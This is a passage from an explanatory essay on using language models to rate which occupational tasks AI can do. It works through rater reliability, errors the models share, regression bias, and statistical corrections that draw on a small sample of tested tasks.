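Running the same model again is a poor check because it mostly repeats its own answers. Using the latest model from each company isn't enough either, since versions of Google's model differed from one another about as much as models from different companies did.

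### Why nine raters leave the shared error in place

To show what a panel of models can and can't correct, Henseke and colleagues divide each rating into four parts:

rating = G + b + d + u

G is the true exposure of the task in that occupation, and b is any error that all the models share. The rater's systematic error, d, is common to models from the same company or of the same version. U is noise specific to one model's rating of one task-occupation pair.

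Differences between the 1,100 pairs account for a variance of 0.0376, and differences between raters add 0.0125. About 28 percent of the rater variance is d, and 72 percent is u. The reliability of a single rating is

0.0376 / (0.0376 + 0.0125) = 0.75

Averaging several models raises this figure by the same formula as for the human coders of O\*NET tasks. Statisticians call it the Spearman–Brown formula, after two psychologists who published it separately in 1910. For nine models, it gives

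(9 × 0.75) / (1 + 8 × 0.75) = 6.75/7 = 0.96

Reliability rises because averaging nine independent errors divides their variance by nine. Replacing 0.0125 with 0.0125/9 in the first calculation gives the same figure. The formula assumes the nine raters are interchangeable, but five of them came from OpenAI and may share that company's habits. Allowing for this lowers the result only to about 0.95.

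As with human raters, averaging does not reduce the shared error, b. Here b also counts as a difference between pairs, so it is part of the variance of 0.0376. Suppose a third of that variance is shared error, unrelated to true exposure.

| Number of models | Reliability | Share of variance that is true exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.96 | 64% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 67% |

The one third is invented. The real share could be zero or much higher, and the nine models' ratings cannot reveal it.

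The models could easily share an error because they learned from much of the same text, including public debate about which jobs AI threatens. Their ratings might repeat that debate instead of assessing the work. Henseke and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing their index with both versions of the 2023 scores. It correlated 0.76 with the human version and 0.75 with GPT-4's, so the models agreed with GPT-4 no more than with people. But people also read about AI, so they could share the same error.

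Workers' reports provide some outside evidence for the models' ratings. Workers in jobs the models rated as more exposed were more likely to say they used AI software, but not more likely to report using automated machinery. About two thirds of the link with AI use remained after Henseke and colleagues accounted for nine other exposure measures, so the ratings contain some information that the older scores lack. But the workers' answers and the models' ratings may both reflect the same public debate. For example, workers may call a problem-solving program "AI" because they have read that AI solves problems.

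*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages eight models' scores for each task, because any single model may score tasks unusually high or low. Averaging makes the order of tasks more reliable, but the overall level of the scores still depends on which models the researchers chose. Adding two models that give high scores would raise the number of jobs counted as "exposed", even if neither the work nor AI had changed.

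### How rater error enters a regression

Economists often use exposure scores to ask whether pay or employment changed more in exposed occupations. Random errors in the scores usually make such a relationship look weaker than it is. If β is the true effect of exposure, V the variance of true exposure and E the variance of the rater's errors, the expected estimate is

β × V / (V + E)

The fraction is the reliability of the scores. If one unit of exposure truly lowers pay by 4 percent, scores with a reliability of 0.75 will show a fall of 3 percent. A reliability of 0.96 gives about 3.8 percent.

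This result requires the errors to be unrelated to anything else that affects pay. Suppose a model overrates jobs that people can do from home, and pay in those jobs rose for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate becomes

(βV + C) / (V + E)

where C measures how closely the rater's errors move with the other influences on pay. With V at 0.75, E at 0.25 and β at −4 percent, a C of 4 percent gives (−3 + 4) / 1, or +1 percent. The true effect is negative, but the estimate is positive. Averaging more models won't correct this if they all overrate the same jobs.

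The estimated effect per unit of exposure also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If two models rank every occupation identically but one model's scores are spread half as widely, the estimate based on that model's scores will be twice as large.

In the study by Yin and colleagues, the size of the estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. Differences in units could explain part of that variation, but not the county-level result, where the estimated effect on employment changed from significantly negative to positive. Yin writes in IZA World of Labor that exposure predicted employment gains under one model, but that positive estimate was not statistically significant and is better described as no clear effect.

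Henseke and colleagues avoid the problem of units by using each occupation's rank. They estimated every result nine times, once per model, and combined the uncertainty as

total variance = W + (1 + 1/9) × B

Here W is the average sampling variance, which comes from observing a limited number of workers or vacancies, and B is the variance between the nine models' estimates. They present this as a rough summary because the models are not a random sample of all possible raters.

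Their pay estimate hardly depends on which model rates exposure. They compared more exposed with less exposed occupations, using a gap equal to the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. Between 2022 and the period after ChatGPT's release, pay in the more exposed occupations fell by about 2 percent relative to pay in the less exposed ones. The estimated fall was between 1.8 and 2.2 percent for all nine models' ratings, and disagreement between the models accounted for about 5 percent of the total variance.

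However, the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been narrowing since before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT was released. Agreement between raters therefore does not show that AI caused the narrowing.

Job vacancies gave a much less stable result. For the same gap in exposure, the combined estimate was a fall in new postings of about 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, and the ratings from all nine models showed a decline. But exposed occupations also tend to be ones that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.82. When Henseke and colleagues allowed vacancies in jobs that can be done from home to follow their own path over time, the combined estimate changed from −0.137 to +0.094 on a logarithmic scale and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

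| New postings | Before accounting for remote work | After |
|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | −0.137 | +0.094 |
| Models with a positive estimate | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Share of variance from disagreement between models | 92% | 98% |

All seven positive estimates were statistically significant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave small negative ones. A researcher who used only one model could have reported either a clear rise in vacancies or no change, depending on the model.

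Accounting for remote work magnifies disagreement between raters because it removes much of the variation they agree on. If occupation scores have a reliability of 0.90, 10 percent of their variance is error. Remote work explains 0.82², or 67 percent, of the variance, which leaves 33 percent. If the rater's errors are unrelated to remote work, the full 10 percent remains and makes up about 30 percent of the remaining variance.

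Sampling error was also very small, because the vacancy data include more than a million combinations of occupation, district and quarter. Rater disagreement therefore accounts for almost all the uncertainty. More vacancy data would make each model's estimate more precise but would not reduce the differences between the nine estimates.

### Whether a narrower question helps

Models agree much better in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the index of how well tasks suit reinforcement learning. Three models rated 17,951 O\*NET tasks. They first decided whether a task requires substantial physical work, which means a score of zero. They scored the other tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as whether a computer can simulate the setting and whether anyone can verify the result. The task's score is the average of the eight, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

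score = (average − 1) / 9 × 100

Tax preparers score 71 as an occupation, the seventh highest of 894.

The models' scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and about 0.97 across occupations. Their average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. The highest was 1.14 times the lowest, compared with 3.6 times for the newer models that used the 2023 rubric.

The correlations between models are weaker evidence than they seem that narrower questions improve agreement, because the decision about physical work could produce them almost alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main rater, gave 44 percent of tasks a zero, and pairs of models agreed on 94 to 95 percent of decisions about whether a task was physical. If the other two models ruled out a similar share, an index with just two values, 0 for physical tasks and 1 for all others, would have correlations of about 0.87 to 0.90, the same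 range as the full index. The narrower questions may still help, because "Can a program check the result?" leaves less room for interpretation than "would AI halve the time?", and averaging eight answers reduces random error within each model. A correlation for the non-physical tasks alone would be a better test of the eight questions.

The similar averages are more convincing evidence that the narrower question made a difference, but the models were also newer than those Yin and colleagues compared, which might explain the similarity. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same three models apply both rubrics to the same tasks.

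The form of the question matters even when the rater stays the same. In a related test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Henseke and colleagues replaced their request for probabilities with the original 2023 rubric, which asks for a single label. The average score rose from 0.38 to 0.54, and the rank agreement with the model's earlier ratings was only 0.57, partly because the coarser labels leave many ties. The new scores were also somewhat worse at predicting which workers use AI.

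Adding the setting to the question can also change the answer. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model judge 18,797 tasks for each of 124 countries, based on whether available technology could credibly take over some of the labour under local conditions. In low-income countries, 43 percent of tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries. An O\*NET label made with an American office in mind may therefore be a poor guide to the same work elsewhere.

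Garg and colleagues recognise that models can agree because they share errors, so they also compared their labels with data on what firms do. In 11 of 12 countries, the country-specific scores were better than fixed scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. This supports including the extra detail in the question, but firms' use of technology depends on cost and infrastructure as well as on what the technology can do.

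A narrower question can also be the wrong one for the reader's purpose. Chief executives and musicians score high on the 2023 rubric. They score low on the reinforcement-learning index because their work is hard to simulate or its quality is a matter of taste, but a language model might still save them a lot of time. Agreement among three models on that index would therefore be of little use to a ministry that wants to know what today's AI can do.

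### Rating from retrieved evidence

Models might also agree more and rate more accurately if they were given evidence along with a one-line task description. Mouchel and colleagues, who argue for measuring exposure from evidence, collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 research abstracts. A search program picked out relevant passages for each of O\*NET's 18,796 tasks. Three openly available models then labelled each task using these passages and survey data on the occupation, such as how much of the work is face to face.

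The retrieved evidence made the labels much more stable. Raising the setting that controls randomness from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of labels without the evidence, but fewer than 1.6 percent with it. Stable labels can still be wrong, though, since a model that always answered "no exposure" would be perfectly stable. The instability also seems to depend on the model and the question, because Henseke and colleagues found that rerunning a model barely changed its ranking even without retrieved evidence.

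Mouchel and colleagues then had five people judge 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed. The judges saw both labels in random order, without the models' reasons. The majority preferred the evidence-based label for 70 percent of the tasks and the other label for 24 percent. This is encouraging, but the judges were the researchers and members of their group, and their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.36). They also did not test any AI system, so the result shows only which labels they found more plausible.

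Models given the evidence also labeled more tasks "no exposure" than GPT-4 had in 2023, and their occupation scores correlated somewhat better with recorded use of Claude. Models without the evidence gave higher scores, which Mouchel and colleagues interpret as exaggerated because they far exceed actual use. But low use does not show that AI cannot do a task, so a method that brings scores closer to usage could be correcting exaggeration or understating what AI can do.

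Retrieved evidence could even add a shared error. If every model retrieves the same enthusiastic article about AI tax software, they may all answer yes, and their agreement will rise whether or not the software works. For occupations that journalists and researchers rarely write about, the models still rely mostly on what they learned in training. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say their method doesn't produce ground truth.

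The clearest benefit of having a model cite evidence for its labels is that other people can check its reasons. Nobody can tell which facts led to the answer when GPT-4 labels a task from its training alone. But if a model cites an article about tax software, for example, a tax preparer can read it and notice that the software only handled returns with a single employer. The researchers can then correct the label or look for better evidence. They can also add new articles without waiting for a new model.

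## Correcting estimates built on imperfect labels

Checking the source behind a label can correct that label, but nobody can do this for 19,000 tasks. Statistical methods aim to correct the totals and averages that researchers calculate from the labels. Some methods use only the labels, for instance by estimating each rater's error rate from the pattern of disagreement. Others require testing AI on a small random sample of tasks, and only these tests add information about what AI can do.

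### Error rates from disagreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records in which observers made mistakes and nobody could look up the true answers. They estimated the true answers together with each observer's error rates.

Applied to feasibility labels, the model has two sets of unknowns. One is the share of tasks, π(k), whose true label is k. The other is a table for each rater, θ, which gives the chance of each recorded label for each true label. A rater might say yes to 90 percent of feasible tasks, for example, but also to 30 percent of infeasible ones. If M raters give a task the labels z₁ to z_M, the probability that its true label is k is proportional to

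π(k) × θ₁(z₁ | k) × θ₂(z₂ | k) × … × θ_M(z_M | k)

A computer starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the shares and error tables. It then uses the formula to re-estimate the true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Multiplying the θs is correct only if the raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose three raters do, and each errs equally often on feasible and infeasible tasks. A and B agree on 74 percent of tasks, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. Let c be twice a rater's accuracy minus one. For any pair, twice the agreement minus one equals the product of their two c's, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So

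c for rater A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

If the raters do better than guessing, rater A is right 90 percent of the time, B 80 percent, and C 70 percent. This calculation doesn't require testing any AI system.

These figures can overrule a majority. If 40 percent of tasks are feasible, and B and C say yes to a task while A says no, the odds that it is feasible are

(0.4/0.6) × (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) = 0.69

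or a probability of 41 percent, so the method sides with A.

Now suppose that B and C learned about AI from the same source and make nearly all the same mistakes. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and they agree on 95 percent of tasks. A is still right 90 percent of the time and agrees with each of them on 66 percent. Because B and C agree so often, the calculation now puts their accuracy at 97 percent and A's at 67 percent, so the best rater appears to be the worst.

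If all three make the same mistake, the method treats it as the truth. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that shared errors can be internally consistent, leaving no contradiction to find. An extension called GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also estimates how difficult each item is. This wouldn't help, because a task on which everyone makes the same mistake looks easy.

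The method is most promising for panels whose members have different weaknesses, such as AI researchers and tax preparers. It suits language models less well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so among accurate models and models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as

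10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes.

### One analysis per rater

A researcher can also leave the labels uncorrected and repeat the whole analysis with each rater's labels. Henseke and colleagues did this with nine models as raters. They combined the results using a rule Donald Rubin published in 1987 for surveys in which analysts fill in missing answers several times with plausible values. With m raters, the combined estimate is the average of the m separate estimates, and its variance is W + (1 + 1/m) × B, where W is the average sampling variance and B is the variance between the estimates. The 1/m term accounts for the limited number of raters.

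In one of the nine-model analyses, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of job exposure was associated with a 22.6 percentage point increase in workers' likelihood of reporting that they used AI software. The standard error from sampling alone was 2.7 points. Disagreement between the models contributed another 2.0 points, so the combined standard error was √(2.7² + 2.0²), or 3.4 points.

The spread between raters doesn't reflect errors they share, such as those caused by a flaw in their common rubric. Suppose three models label the same random sample of 600 tasks and call 38, 40 and 42 percent of them feasible. Each figure has a sampling standard error of 2 points, so the within-rater variance W is 4, and the between-rater variance B is also 4. The total variance is 4 + (4/3) × 4 = 9.3, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. If tests showed that AI can do only 28 percent of tasks,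 the combined estimate of 40 percent would be almost four standard errors too high.

### Testing a small sample

A test can reveal a shared error because its result doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average, their estimator is

corrected average = mean prediction on all tasks + mean of (checked value − prediction) on the sample

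Suppose a model's labels call 40 percent of 19,000 tasks feasible. A researcher draws 200 tasks at random and tests an AI system on each. The labels call 42 percent of these 200 feasible, but the AI passes only 30 percent of the tests. The corrected figure is

40 + (30 − 42) = 28 percent

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". It requires no assumption about how the labels were produced or how accurate they are, except that the researcher did not use the 200 tests to produce them.

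The standard error depends on how much the differences vary. Suppose that of the 84 sampled tasks labelled feasible, 30 failed, and of the 116 labelled infeasible, 6 passed. The difference is −1 for 30 tasks, +1 for 6 and 0 for the other 164. Its variance is 36/200 − (24/200)² = 0.166, so the standard error is

√(0.166/200) = 2.9 percentage points

and the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 34 percent. The 40 percent adds almost no uncertainty, because the labels cover the whole list. These labels matched the tests on 82 percent of the sample, which sounds respectable, yet they overstated the total by 12 points.

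The tests alone would have given an estimate of 30 percent, with a margin of 6.4 points instead of 5.6, so the labels add only as much precision as about 50 more tests would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a weight λ. With the best weight for this example, 0.59, the estimate is 28.8 percent and the margin is 4.9 points, the same precision as testing about 340 tasks. If the labels were useless, the best weight would be close to 0, and the estimate would depend on the tests alone.

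The checked sample also makes the choice of model less important. If the researcher corrected three models' labels with the same 200 tests, all three corrected figures would estimate the same quantity, however strict or generous each model's labels were.

The correction depends on how the researcher chooses the sample. Suppose the labels overstate feasibility by 4 percentage points among the half of tasks that are easy to test and by 20 points among the rest. A researcher who tests only the easy half will correct the 40 percent estimate to about 36 percent instead of 28. The standard error will not reflect this mistake, and testing 2,000 easy tasks instead of 200 will only narrow the interval around 36.

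The sample doesn't have to give every task an equal chance, though. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, require only that the researcher know each item's chance of selection and that no chance be zero. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with

prediction + (R / π) × (checked value − prediction)

where R is 1 for checked items and 0 for the others, and π here is the chance of selection. A researcher could use it to test doubtful office tasks often and obviously physical ones rarely.

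In one trial, a language model sorted misinformation from other text with 78 percent accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated directly from its labels was off by 9 points, and the 95 percent interval contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time. After the estimate was corrected with 100 expert labels, the interval contained the true share 96 percent of the time.

These methods correct averages but leave the individual labels as unreliable as before. With 200 tests for 19,000 tasks, each tested task represents 95 tasks. A task that is labeled feasible but fails its test gets the value 1 + 95 × (0 − 1) = −94, which means nothing for that task. Egami and colleagues designed their method for analyses in which the label is the outcome. Economists usually use exposure to explain another outcome, such as pay, which requires a different version of the method.

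### When the checked values are opinions

Suppose that nobody runs an AI system. A panel of experts studies the 200 sampled tasks instead and calls 38 percent of them feasible. The same formula gives

40 + (38 − 42) = 36 percent

The corrected figure of 36 percent is a good estimate of the share that the experts would have called feasible if they had studied all 19,000 tasks. It may well be better than the model's 40 percent, but it is still 8 points above the 28 percent that tests would give. More expert labels would make the estimate more precise but would not move it towards 28 percent, because the correction moves an estimate towards whatever the checked values measure, which here is expert opinion.

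This hardly matters in many other fields. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, define the correct label as what the researcher or a suitable expert would record after careful reading. Such reading more or less settles one of their examples, the policy topic of a bill in Congress, but not whether AI can "prepare or assist in preparing simple to complex tax returns." Egami and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the checked labels.

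A test graded by a language model has a similar weakness. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI output with professionals' work, which is much cheaper than hiring graders. If the grader also favours the polished but wrong answers that misled the raters, part of the shared error will remain after the check.

### What a real test requires

A test needs a named AI system with its settings, the files and instructions a worker would have, a pass mark, graders who don't know which output came from AI, and a date, because each of these affects the result. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42 percent of their usual length. A test that gives the model everything it needs can therefore overstate how well it would do in an office. Their graders saw unlabelled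 files but could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok occasionally named itself.

The pass mark may matter most. In tests by Mertens and colleagues, workers judged 60 percent of outputs usable without edits, 50 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better than an average worker's.

Patwardhan and colleagues also provide figures for estimating the cost. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, worth $361 at median wages, and a grader needed 109 minutes, worth $86. One human answer and one grading would cost $447 per task. The researchers graded nine comparisons per task for each model, which brings the cost to $361 + 9 × $86 = $1,135. A sample of 200 tasks would cost between $89,000 and $227,000, excluding the cost of writing and reviewing the tasks, running the model, and paying experienced professionals more than the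 median wage. The human answers can be reused for the next model, but the grading has to be repeated.

For a 95 percent margin of error m, the number of tasks needed is roughly

n = (1.96/m)² × variance

The variance is 0.21 for the tests alone in the example and 0.125 with the labels at their best weight.

| Margin of error | Tests alone | Tests plus labels | Cost with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
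| 10 points | 81 | 48 | $21,000 to $54,000 |
| 5 points | 323 | 192 | $86,000 to $218,000 |
| 3 points | 897 | 534 | $239,000 to $606,000 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for such calculations. The prices apply to computer-based work, and a fair test of a robot on a roof would cost far more. But most physical tasks don't need an elaborate test if the question is only what a language model can do.

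These samples are affordable for a national estimate, but a 5-point margin of error for each of O\*NET's 22 job families would take about 4,200 tests and cost $1.9 million to $4.8 million. A researcher studying only tax preparers might as well test all 12 of their tasks.

The result also goes out of date quickly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best models' success rate on text-based tasks rose by 8 to 10 points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025. At that pace, an estimate with a 5-point margin falls behind by the whole margin in six to eight months.

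### What exposure research has tried

Nobody seems yet to have corrected exposure labels with a random sample of tested tasks. Mouchel and colleagues do something similar by adjusting seven models' labels to fit an outside measure, but that measure is recorded use of Claude. Their method can only combine the models' own scores, and they explain that it gives more weight to the most conservative model because most tasks have no recorded use. The adjustment therefore moves the index towards what people use Claude for, which may be much less than what AI can do.

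Mertens and colleagues tested AI on tasks, but those tasks were not a random sample. GPT-4's screening kept 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, so the other 7,018 had no chance of selection. Workers then picked tasks from a list for their occupation, so each remaining task's chance of selection is unknown. Even if the tested tasks were typical of the 11,768, the 60 percent success rate would put the average for all tasks between 38 percent, if AI failed every excluded task, and 75 percent, if it passed them all. The true average is probably near the lower end, since many of the excluded tasks are physical. Testing a few hundred tasks drawn at random from the whole list, including those GPT-4 ruled out, would narrow that range.
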